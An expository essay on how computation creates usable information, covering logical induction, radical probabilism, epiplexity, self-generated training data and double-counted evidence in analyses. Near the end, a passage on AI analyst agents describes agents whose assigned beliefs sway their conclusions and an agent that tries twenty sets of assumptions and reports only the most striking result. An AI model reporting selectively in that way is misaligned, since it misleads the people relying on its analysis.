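Someone using Garber's calculator must still be certain of every truth that follows from the way "and", "or" and "not" combine its sentences. With enough sentences, some of these truths are extremely complicated. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, take this objection from the philosopher Ellery Eells and add that people fail to see the consequences of their beliefs because reasoning takes effort, which a smaller language does not represent. Hacking's proposal, by contrast, requires too little, because it allows people to miss any inference, however trivial.

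A reasoner would still have to be logically omniscient even if it were required to be certain only of whatever follows in one obvious step from what it is already certain of. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so a reasoner that met this requirement at each step would be certain of the conclusion of every proof from its premises.

Skipper and Bjerring avoid this by describing what a reasoner can come to believe. They measure its resources by n, the number of inference steps it can take. If B follows from A in n steps, and the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.7, then some course of n-step reasoning will raise its probability for B to at least 0.7 if it is not already that high. Until it has done that reasoning, it may give B any probability. For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain needs one step to become at least 70% confident of rain or snow. With n = 0 a reasoner can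 infer nothing, and as n grows without limit it approaches the ideal Bayesian.

This fits a reader who works through a written proof line by line. It fits the discovery of proofs less well, because n counts only the steps of a proof, not the work of finding it. By this measure, anyone in 1644 who could multiply large numbers could prove 2^67 − 1 composite, though nobody then knew Cole's two factors.

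Critics have also objected that the framework describes what a reasoner can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody ought to draw every conclusion they can, because most are useless. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what probability a reasoner should give to a conclusion it hasn't reached yet. Without such a probability for R, we can't use Garber's rule to calculate how much a proof should change the reasoner's probabilities.

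### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction gives a way to set these probabilities before a proof is found. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence in a formal mathematical language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.5 on some day, anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents that day.

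A slow deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes theorems one after another. These theorems settle what the shares are worth, but the process may take an enormous time to reach a particular sentence. Meanwhile, the shares are traded by efficient computer programs, meaning that the time each one needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The logical induction criterion is, roughly, that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

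The criterion forces prices to follow a pattern before its individual cases are proved. Suppose a program prints an even number for every input. Each day the market prices a new sentence stating that the output for that day's input is even, and the proof appears only much later. If the price were always 50 cents, a simple trader could exploit the market. With $10 it could hold 20 unproved shares, collect $1 whenever a proof came out, and use the money to buy more, so its profits would grow without limit. The price of each day's sentence must therefore approach $1 as the days go on, long before its proof appears.

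Sentences that cannot both be true constrain each other's prices in the same way. Suppose a share in "this run of the program will output 0" and a share in "this run of the program will output 1" each cost 80 cents. A trader who sells one of each takes in $1.60 and pays out at most $1. If the market kept making mistakes like this, the trader's gains would have no limit, so the market must eventually stop making them, even when it cannot yet run the program.

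When sentences follow no usable pattern, their prices settle at the frequency with which such sentences are true. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the sentence "the nth digit is a 7" is eventually priced at about 10 cents. The prior odds for 2^67 − 1 are a rough estimate of the same kind, based on how often similar numbers are composite.

When the deductive process publishes a proof, the share is sure to pay $1. A trader can then profit by buying at any lower price, day after day, so the price must rise to $1 in the long run, though the criterion doesn't require it to get there on the day of the proof. The criterion also doesn't fix how much the proof should change the prices of other sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues mention Yitang Zhang's 2014 theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, which tempted them to believe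 more strongly that infinitely many pairs are only two apart. In a logical inductor, the effect of such a theorem on related prices would depend on which traders had profited from similar links in the past.

All the guarantees concern the long run. The sequence of prices would still satisfy the criterion if the first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days. So the criterion alone doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's price for a particular sentence will be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but they describe it as impractical. It wastes computing power and doesn't select which questions to work on.

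Their paper deals only with logical uncertainty. Its method could have given Einstein a probability that the theory yields 43 seconds, but he would still have needed something like Garber's rule to get from that to a probability that the theory is true.

### Changing one's mind without learning anything for certain

Both Garber's rule and the deductive process assume that a statement becomes certain at some moment, but real calculations seldom remove all doubt. Einstein, for example, had made enough slips in 1913 to have reason for some doubt in 1915, and he wrote the 1915 paper in a hurry.

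Richard Jeffrey had worked out a rule for a similar difficulty with observations. Somebody who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may come away more confident that it is green, without being certain of the colour or of any other statement that sums up the experience. Jeffrey's rule, which Garber accepts for uncertain observations, takes the new probability of "green" as given and spreads its effects to everything else. The same formula works for an uncertain calculation. Suppose that Einstein has gone through his sums once and is 90% sure that the theory gives about 43 seconds. Of the 84 theories in the example that give some other figure, 8 are right. The probability of his theory becomes

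0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 8/84 ≈ 0.68

This formula keeps the conditional probabilities, 0.75 and 8/84, fixed. Jeffrey's wider view, radical probabilism, allows thinking to change those too. Einstein's case suggests why a reasoner might want that. In 1913 he took it for granted that only one component of the metric (the quantity that describes the geometry of space and time) could vary in a weak, unchanging gravitational field. According to Janssen and Renn, the new calculation freed him from this prejudice. This change is hard to see as conditioning on a sentence to which he had already assigned a probability. He had come to see the problem differently, which could shift many of his conditional probabilities.

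Radical probabilists judge whether changes in probability are rational by how the probabilities behave over time. A reasoner's current probability should equal the average probability it expects to have later. If it is at 20% today but expects, on average, to be at 50% after an afternoon of honest thought, something is wrong with the 20%. A bookmaker who knew this could buy bets from the reasoner now and sell them back later at a higher price, making a profit on average. The probabilities also should not swing back and forth forever. The first condition applies only to changes the reasoner trusts. For example, people don't have to defer today to the opinions they would hold after a blow to the head. The theory largely leaves the reasoner to decide which ways of thinking deserve trust.

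A more traditional Bayesian can object that this retreat from certainty is unnecessary. A machine could condition on the fact that it received a certain message, or that its calculation printed a certain figure, and then work out how likely this was under each hypothesis. That may be good engineering for a camera, but applying it to a reasoner's own thinking requires a model of how that thinking goes wrong, and a bounded reasoner has no complete model of itself. Jeffrey's followers can also point out that the two approaches share much of their mathematics. Almost any change in probabilities can be written afterwards as a set of Bayes factors, as long as no probability rises from zero, but radical probabilism doesn't specify those factors in advance.

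Logical induction is in some ways a precise version of radical probabilism. The probability it assigns to a sentence can change every day, even on days when the deductive process has produced nothing about that sentence.

### Reading the same proof again

Under Garber's rule, reading the Mercury calculation a second time should not change a reasoner's probabilities. R has probability 1 after the first reading, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing, which is also why old evidence changed nothing in Glymour's argument. Garber remarks that Mercury's perihelion no longer raises anyone's confidence in general relativity once they have absorbed the theory. It is still good evidence, he would say, because it would raise their confidence if they did not already know it.

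How much a second reading changes the reader's probabilities depends on what the reader retains from the first. The table uses the same numbers as before and assumes that the reader ends up certain that the theory gives 43 seconds.

| What the reader retains | Probability of the theory before rereading | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the theory gives 43 seconds | 75% | 75% |
| 90% confidence that it does | 68% | 75% |
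| Nothing from the first reading | 20% | 75% |

Rereading restores what the reader has forgotten, but it doesn't justify raising the theory's probability above 75%. A reader who treated the second reading as new evidence would multiply the odds by 12 again and arrive at 36 to 1, or 97%.

That mistake is easiest to make when a reader remembers a probability but forgets the calculation behind it. A reader who remembers only the 75% may find the calculation again, treat it as new evidence, and raise a probability that already includes it. Garber's rule cannot prevent this, because it starts from the reader's present probabilities and does not track how the reader reached them.

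A reader may also still have the result but fail to use it. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, approaches Glymour's problem through fragmentation, the idea that a mind keeps its beliefs in separate parts and doesn't use all of them on every question. Rereading a proof can help such a reader connect a result they already have to the question at hand.

In Skipper and Bjerring's framework, a reader who remembers a proof's conclusion needs no further reasoning steps to reach it. A reader who has forgotten it must repeat the proof's n steps, but does not have to search for them if the text is at hand. In a logical inductor, publishing the same theorem again does not change what any share will pay. If forgetting made the price of a proved sentence repeatedly fall back to 50 cents, a trader could buy each time and make a certain profit of 50 cents a share. These falls would violate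 the logical induction criterion only if they continued forever.

Under radical probabilism, a reader who is not yet certain of a theory cannot expect a careful second reading of its derivation to raise the theory's probability on average. For the reader at 68%, there is a 0.9 probability that the calculation holds up and the theory rises to 75%. There is a 0.1 probability that the calculation gives another figure and the theory falls to about 10%. The average is about 68%, which is the reader's current probability. The second reading still provides new information, because it partly checks the derivation.

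## How to measure the information that computation creates

Einstein's Mercury calculation had a Bayes factor of 12 in the example, but that figure covers only one result and one theory. Developers need a measure for whole datasets to judge whether a million pages of a model's own text are worth training on. The usual measures come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and they seem to show that such text is worthless.

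### The data processing inequality

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. Learning that something with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The average over all outcomes is the entropy, H. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W.

In the earlier example of the wells, let W be whether a well is contaminated. At even odds, the uncertainty is one bit. The result X of the test kit, which is right for 80% of wells, leaves 0.72 bits, so I(X;W) is 0.28 bits. The text Y that a model writes from the result, "80%" or "20%", also carries 0.28 bits about the well. If copying errors swap a tenth of the figures, Y points the right way for only 74% of wells, and its information falls to 0.17 bits. No other way of producing Y from X can raise it above 0.28. This is the data processing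 inequality:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The proof splits the information that X and Y jointly carry about W in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y | X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X | Y)

If the model computed Y from X alone, Y adds no information once X is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. The inequality applies to derivations as well as restated beliefs, because a proof or simulation computed from X alone also counts as Y.

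Entropy obeys a similar rule. Running a deterministic program f on X never increases it, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Training left megabytes of information in the network's weights, and the network plays better than any human. Yet by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the measure's underlying assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone.

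### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They choose a family V of predictors, for example all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(W) is the lowest average number of bits by which any predictor in V is surprised by W, and H_V(W | X) is the lowest average for predictors that can also read X. The difference is the V-information:

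I_V(X→W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the two can differ greatly. An intercepted message in code may have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited time could break the code, but a reader who cannot break it gets no usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting the message raises the usable information, even though decryption is only a computation on the same message. V-information therefore violates the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues state that computation can create it.

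Finzi and colleagues object that V limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it takes to find one. A network that happens to have the enemy's key in its weights belongs to V even if nobody could ever find the key. They also want to measure how much a reader learns from a text, but H_V measures only what remains unpredictable.

### Structure and noise

Their own proposal uses two measures, which come from a thought experiment about sending a dataset X to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then uses those probabilities to encode the actual one. A dataset with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The program must run within a time limit T, and the best program, P*, is the one that minimizes the expected total:

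P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over datasets. The epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program, P*. It measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with that program. It measures what still looks random to the observer.

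Made-up numbers for datasets of a million bits show how the two fit together.

| Program | Length | Cost of encoding the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the main patterns | 5,000 | 600,000 | 605,000 |
| Uses many rare patterns as well | 50,000 | 590,000 | 640,000 |
| Simulates the process behind the data, but exceeds the time limit | 1,000 | 300,000 | 301,000 |

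The best program within the time limit uses the main patterns, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. For an observer with enough time to run the simulation, the same data would have an epiplexity of only 1,000 bits and half the time-bounded entropy.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method records how many bits are needed to encode each piece of training data when the network first processes it, subtracts the number needed with the fully trained network, and adds up the differences. This sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for trivial patterns, because it falls at once. It is large when the network keeps learning for a long time. A more rigorous method usually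 gives values several times smaller but tends to rank datasets similarly.

### A million bits from a short seed

Theorem 12 in the same paper shows how much of the new quantity a deterministic program can create. It concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. No efficient program (in the same sense as for the traders in logical induction) can distinguish that string from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, ε. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as modern cryptography does. If G turns a random seed U_k of k bits into n bits, then for some constant c

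H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c

where "Poly" stands for efficient observers. Take a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. But if the last two terms are negligible, the time-bounded entropy rises by almost 999,744 bits.

To prove the theorem, suppose an efficient program is used to encode the output in fewer than n bits. To save at least 10 bits on a string, the program must give that string at least 2^10 times the probability that coin tosses would give it. Because probabilities sum to 1, it can do this for at most one string in 1,024, so coin tosses produce such a string at most once in 1,024 attempts. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, the program could be used to tell its output from coin tosses, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies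 to savings of any size, and adding them up shows that no efficient program can save more than about 2 + nε bits on average. Encoding the seed takes at most k bits plus a constant, and the theorem follows by subtraction.

### Three cellular automata

Pseudorandom strings are pure noise to an efficient observer. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether a simple computation can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and the experiment used rules 15, 30 and 54.

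The researchers filled the row's 64 cells at random, ran the rule for 1,000 steps to let the early irregularities die out, and recorded the result as the starting row. Then they ran the rule for another 48 steps and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the final row from the starting row. They estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for a test set of 100 million tokens (the units such a network reads and writes), counting only the final rows.

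| Rule | New value of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Did not fall | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

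Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps flip every value an even number of times, so the final row is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network can learn these regularities and use them to predict much of the final row without working through every step. Shannon's measure doesn't distinguish the three rules. The starting row and the rule fully determine the final row, so the entropy of the final row given both is zero in all three cases.

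Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as intractable to predict with limited computation, but running the rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary program does almost instantly. In another of their experiments, a transformer learned to predict 8 steps of the same rule. The maximal entropy therefore describes what these networks could extract when they had to give the final row straight away, and isn't a limit for every program with the same computing time.

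In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks produced the intermediate rows one after another before giving the final row, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. With little computing power, they did worse than networks that answered directly. Above a threshold they suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short update rule and were applying it. The networks that answered directly instead had to learn more and more of the travelling patterns. A larger epiplexity can thus mean that the reader has missed a simpler explanation.

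### Computations that are hard to undo

A computation that is easy to undo creates little information, even for a limited observer. If a short, fast program can recover the input from the output, an observer who receives the output can run that program and use whatever it knows about the input. The total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy therefore rises by no more than about the length of the program, as long as the observer has time to run it. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people who want synthetic data to contain something new should avoid computations with a simple and efficient inverse.

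Multiplication shows why the order of information matters. If a text gives two large primes and then their product, a reader who can multiply is not surprised by the product. If the product comes first, it determines the primes, but they still look almost random to a reader who cannot factor it. Shannon's measure gives the same total for both orders. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded totals differ for one-way permutations, which are functions that rearrange all strings of a given length and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The gap grows faster than any fixed multiple of the logarithm of the length.

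A hard inverse can produce structure as well as noise. The researchers trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the network has to work out the moves from the board, and it had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from the second order were no better than the others at chess puzzles, but they were clearly better at judging which side a position favours.

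How much information a computation creates also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates market crises to train a risk model. The epiplexity of the simulator's output can collapse if the risk model also receives the simulator's code.

### Must something come in from outside?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the data processing inequality to defend a much stricter view of synthetic data. Suppose a model M_t writes a dataset, and developers train the next model, M_(t+1), on nothing else. The new model then depends on the world W only through the old one, so

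I(W; M_(t+1)) ≤ I(W; M_t)

At best, the model's information about the world stays the same from round to round, and sampling and training errors normally reduce it. Randomness alone doesn't help, because it produces a variety of texts without showing which of them are right. Li and colleagues call such a loop closed. An external signal S can open it, for example a test suite, a proof checker or a judge that doesn't change along with the model. The limit then becomes

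I(W; M_(t+1)) ≤ I(W; M_t) + I(W; S | M_t)

Li and colleagues saw a closed loop fail when they repeatedly retrained a model on its own verdicts. The model judged whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer itself. It accepted fewer answers in each round, until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers never changed.

Much of the apparent conflict between Li and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues arises because they use "information" in different senses. Li and colleagues measure information about a source outside the model, while Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity measures what a limited observer can extract from a text. Suppose a model simulates groundwater from existing measurements. The output may contain a lot of learnable structure, but nobody can learn more from it about a particular well than the measurements imply. If the simulation describes the soil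 wrongly, the structure is still learnable, but conclusions drawn from it may be false. Physicists face this risk too, and Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) warn in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that simulations which do not match reality can lead to false discoveries.

In mathematics, however, the inequality does not explain well why external signals help. A proof checker's verdict is fully determined by its code and the text of the proof, so a model that already has both gains no new information from it in Shannon's sense. Yet Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the most reliable signals, and they have good evidence, including systems that reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The verdict is useful because the model could not reliably have predicted it with its own computing power. This is a gain in usable information, which the inequality does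 not limit. The advice to use a checker is sound, but justifying it requires a theory of observers with limited computing power.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two views. It studies language models that set themselves problems, solve them and grade the solutions. All three steps use the same weights, so they create no new Shannon information. But setting or checking a problem is often easier than solving it, and a model can use this difference to teach itself. The problems must be hard enough to leave something to learn, but not so hard that the solutions look like noise. Liu and colleagues still expect a loop without outside material to eventually stop yielding anything new to learn, because a fixed source contains only a finite amount of information.

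In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested a loop without any outside check, using two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy generated text and the other trained on it. The first copy received a reward whenever a new batch of its text made the second better at predicting all the text generated so far. This improvement is an estimate of the gain in epiplexity.

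The learner's perplexity on real web text rose from 24.7 to 27.4, meaning it predicted that text less well. After further training on GLUE, a set of language tests, the learner scored 76.7 on average and the original GPT-2 scored 73.9. Text from a writer that had received no rewards raised the score almost as much, to 76.0. When both copies started from random weights, there was no gain.

Li and colleagues would predict the worse perplexity. The better test scores are consistent with their view, because the GLUE training used labelled examples from outside the loop, and practice on synthetic text may have helped the network use them. The gain is uncertain, because about 2.2 of the 2.8 points come from a single test of grammatical judgment, on which the original model's score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points over three runs. Su and colleagues call the result preliminary.

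### The three records about 2^67 − 1

If someone asks whether 2^67 − 1 is composite, the restated belief, the long argument and the pair of factors all provide no information by Shannon's measure, just as they would to a perfect Bayesian.

For a limited reader, usable information can be calculated separately for each record. Suppose the reader starts at odds of 7 to 5 that the number is composite, a probability of about 58%. The reader's surprise at learning that it is composite is then log₂(1/0.58), or 0.78 bits. Accepting the "90%" lowers that surprise to 0.15 bits, so the restated belief provides 0.63 bits of usable information. The factors lower it to zero, so they provide the full 0.78. The difference looks small because the question has only two answers. Writing down the smaller factor takes up to 28 bits, and the line with the factors provides all of them, while "90%" provides almost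 none.

Usable information can also be negative. If the restated belief had been "probably prime, 90%", a reader who accepted it would have lost about 2.5 bits. Calculating that loss requires already knowing that the number is composite.

Suppose the long argument consists of Lucas's test, which takes 65 rounds of squaring for this number and produces remainders of up to 21 digits. A model that can do this arithmetic without error can predict every line from the one before, so the text contains no surprises for it. To a model that is far from able to do the arithmetic, most of the digits are noise. A model in between could learn the procedure from thousands of such texts and then apply it to other exponents.

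Epiplexity measures this kind of gain, which requires a large collection of records. A single pair of factors doesn't help with any other number, but thousands of restated beliefs could teach a model something general, such as that small exponents give primes more often than large ones.

### Noise and learnable mistakes

High time-bounded entropy doesn't by itself make a text worth training on. The million pseudorandom bits have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the bits' epiplexity is barely more than a constant, so an efficient learner gets nothing from them. Su and colleagues saw something close to this in practice when they rewarded the writer only for progress on the current batch. The writer drifted towards text on which GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 170, compared with 25 for real text.

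Epiplexity excludes such noise, but it measures only the amount of structure in a text. Finzi and colleagues caution that the structure may be irrelevant to the task. It may also be wrong. Suppose a program runs Lucas's test but subtracts 3 in each round instead of 2. It prints the same kind of remainders in the same format, and a model could learn the faulty procedure about as easily as the correct one. A thousand of the program's derivations would have roughly the same epiplexity as a thousand correct ones. Somebody has to rework at least one step to find the mistake.

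## Analyses that combine old data with new computation

Most scientific text that a model writes combines data, such as a set of measurements, with computation, such as averaging, curve fitting or simulation. A later model may already have the data in its training set but never have done the computation.

Let D be the data and s the conclusion of the analysis. The later model should learn "D implies s", or more often "D makes s this probable", rather than treat s as a further observation alongside D. The target posterior already reflects whatever D implies, so a correct analysis moves the Predictor towards it, but counting s as an observation can move the Predictor past the target.

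### Four measurements and their average

Suppose the nitrate level in a well differs from the district average by an unknown number of milligrams per litre. Before a model receives any measurements, its probabilities for this difference follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. It then receives four measurements of the difference, which average 1.0 and have independent errors, each with variance 1.

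With normal distributions the calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and so does each measurement, which makes 5 in total. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the measurements, weighted by precision:

mean = (1 × 0 + 4 × 1.0) / 5 = 0.80

variance = 1 / 5 = 0.20

An earlier model averaged the data and wrote "the average of four measurements is 1.0". If a later model has the same four measurements but counts this sentence as four new ones, it will calculate a mean of 8/9 (0.89) and a variance of 1/9 (0.11). This estimate is too high, and its uncertainty is too low.

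The same sentence can help a model that has used less of the data. Suppose the later model has processed only the first measurement, which was 2.0, so its mean is 1.0 and its variance is 0.5. The model learns from the report that the four measurements add up to 4.0, so the other three must add up to 2.0. Including these gives a mean of (0 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 5 = 0.80 and a variance of 0.20, the same as if the model had processed all four measurements itself.

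| Measurements the reader has processed | Use of the report | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | As a computation on those four | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All four | As four new measurements | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The first only | None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The first only | As a computation that includes the first | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The first only | As four new measurements | 1.00 | 0.17 |

### What an argument passes on from uncertain premises

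An analysis usually needs premises besides the measurements. To conclude that a well's water exceeds the legal limit, someone might assume that the sample came from that well, that the laboratory calibrated its instrument, and that the limit is current. If the argument is valid and all the premises are true, the conclusion is true. But if each premise is only 95% probable, the conclusion can be less than 95% probable.

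The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the answer that the logician Ernest Adams built on. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, U. Then for a valid argument from premises p₁ to pₙ,

U(conclusion) ≤ U(p₁) + … + U(pₙ)

The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false. If three premises each have a probability of 0.95, the conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.85. The worst case is that no two premises are ever false together, so the probability that all three are true is only 0.85. That probability is about 0.857 if the premises are independent, and 0.95 if they are always false together. The conclusion may also be true when a premise is false, which would make its probability higher.

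If a model gave each of the three premises a probability of 0.95 and the conclusion 0.6 before reading the argument, its probabilities were inconsistent. It can raise the conclusion's probability to at least 0.85 or lower its probabilities for the premises, and the argument alone does not determine which it should do.

This bound is weak for long arguments. With twenty premises at 0.95, it guarantees nothing. Redundancy helps, as Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people say in a telephone survey that they are Democrats. The conclusion "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all thousand answers, but "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the bound guarantees nothing for the first conclusion.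 For the second, the expected number of wrong answers among the 629 is 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, and the conclusion is at least 79% probable.

If the errors were independent, fewer than one survey in a billion would have 30 or more. The difference between that and 21% comes entirely from assuming independence, which Adams and Levine regard as an inductive assumption rather than part of logic. The assumption would be false if, for example, one interviewer had invented a whole batch of answers.

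### A reanalysis with a new assumption

Analysts often leave one premise unstated, the model of how the data arose. The nitrate calculation assumed independent errors. Suppose somebody reanalyses the same four measurements, assuming that they all came from one instrument whose calibration error has a variance of 1. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four share, so the average has a variance of 1.25 instead of 0.25. The posterior mean falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and the variance rises from 0.20 to 0.56.

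Each result correctly states what the data imply under one assumption, and a later model can learn both in that form. Its own answer then depends on how probable it finds each assumption. If it starts at even odds, the average of 1.0 favours independent errors by a factor of only about 1.1, and the combined answer has a mean of 0.63 and a variance of 0.40. Treating 0.80 and 0.44 as independent estimates would give a variance of 0.15, which is too small because both come from the same four measurements.

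A reanalysis like this can supply a hypothesis as well as computation. The target posterior accounts for the shared error if the prior allows for it, but the Predictor may never have considered that possibility.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents received the same dataset and hypothesis and chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical method to use. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), their conclusions varied about as much as those of human research teams do in similar studies, and the choice of language model and the persona assigned to the agent shifted the results even in methodologically sound runs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026)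 found differences even between runs with identical settings.

An agent can try twenty sets of assumptions and report the one that gives the most striking result. This misleads a reader who takes the result as typical of what the data imply. But the statement "under assumption A, these data imply s" stays true however the agent chose A. A reader who learns only this statement still has to judge how plausible A is, and the agent's choice of A may be poor evidence of that.

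### A simulation fitted to the same data

Simulations usually contain quantities that nobody knows precisely, such as how fast water seeps through the soil. Developers calibrate, or tune, a simulation by choosing values for these quantities that make its output match the measurements. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) argue that, under Bayesian reasoning, a single use of the data can both calibrate a simulation and support it. Many climate scientists hold instead that only data not used for calibration can support the simulation.

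Suppose two groundwater simulations differ in whether they include a leaking pipe. In each, seepage is equally likely a priori to be slow or fast. The table gives made-up probabilities of the observed data.

| Simulation | If seepage is slow | If seepage is fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a leak | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Without a leak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The data favour slow seepage in both simulations, and favour the leak by a Bayes factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Conditioning on the data makes slow seepage 80% probable with a leak and 75% probable without one. If the developers rerun the simulations with these updated probabilities, the observed data have probabilities of 0.68 and 0.25, a ratio of about 2.7. It is true that the tuned simulation with a leak "reproduces the measurements better", but a reader who mistakes this for new evidence will multiply 2.5 by 2.7 and get 6.8, when the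 right factor is still 2.5.

Steele and Werndl find that Harvey and Kaufmann's comparison of climate models makes legitimate double use of data. The same temperature records narrowed the range of likely values for the cooling effect of aerosols (small particles in the air) and favoured models with both natural and human influences over those with only human influences. Such a comparison does not show that the better model is good, since both may share a false assumption.

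In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016), the same two philosophers argue that another statistical method, cross-validation, supports parts of the case for separate data. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest, which guards against a model so flexible that it would match almost anything.

A tuned simulation can also produce nitrate levels for 500 wells when people measured only 30. An AI model that counted all 500 figures as measurements would be far too confident, because they are derived entirely from the 30 measurements and the simulation's assumptions.

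### Reviews that overlap their sources

A literature review often combines results that also appear separately in the dataset. Medical researchers pool study results in meta-analyses, which weight each study by its precision, and even experts count some results twice. Senn's *Overstating the evidence* describes a review of drugs for chronic lung disease that included both an earlier meta-analysis of two studies and one of those studies on its own. Another review included a trial that compared two long courses of antibiotics (178 and 189 patients) with one short course (197 patients). The reviewers entered it as two trials of 375 and 386 patients, so they counted the 197 short-course patients twice.

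When the overlap is known, the remedy is subtraction. Engineers use it in sensor fusion, which combines estimates from several instruments into one. For two estimates with variances V₁ and V₂ that share information of variance V_shared, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, give the formula

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂ − 1/V_shared

If two reviews each average four nitrate measurements and share two of them, the combined precision is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. Simple addition would give 8. The formula for the combined estimate subtracts the shared measurements in the same way, so a reader needs to know which measurements overlap and what they showed.

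That information is often missing. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that repeated an analysis of one public American health survey, perhaps with slightly different survey years or age limits. They found 411, including six published within a year on the same association of diet and lifestyle with kidney disease. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have since stopped considering studies based on this survey alone.

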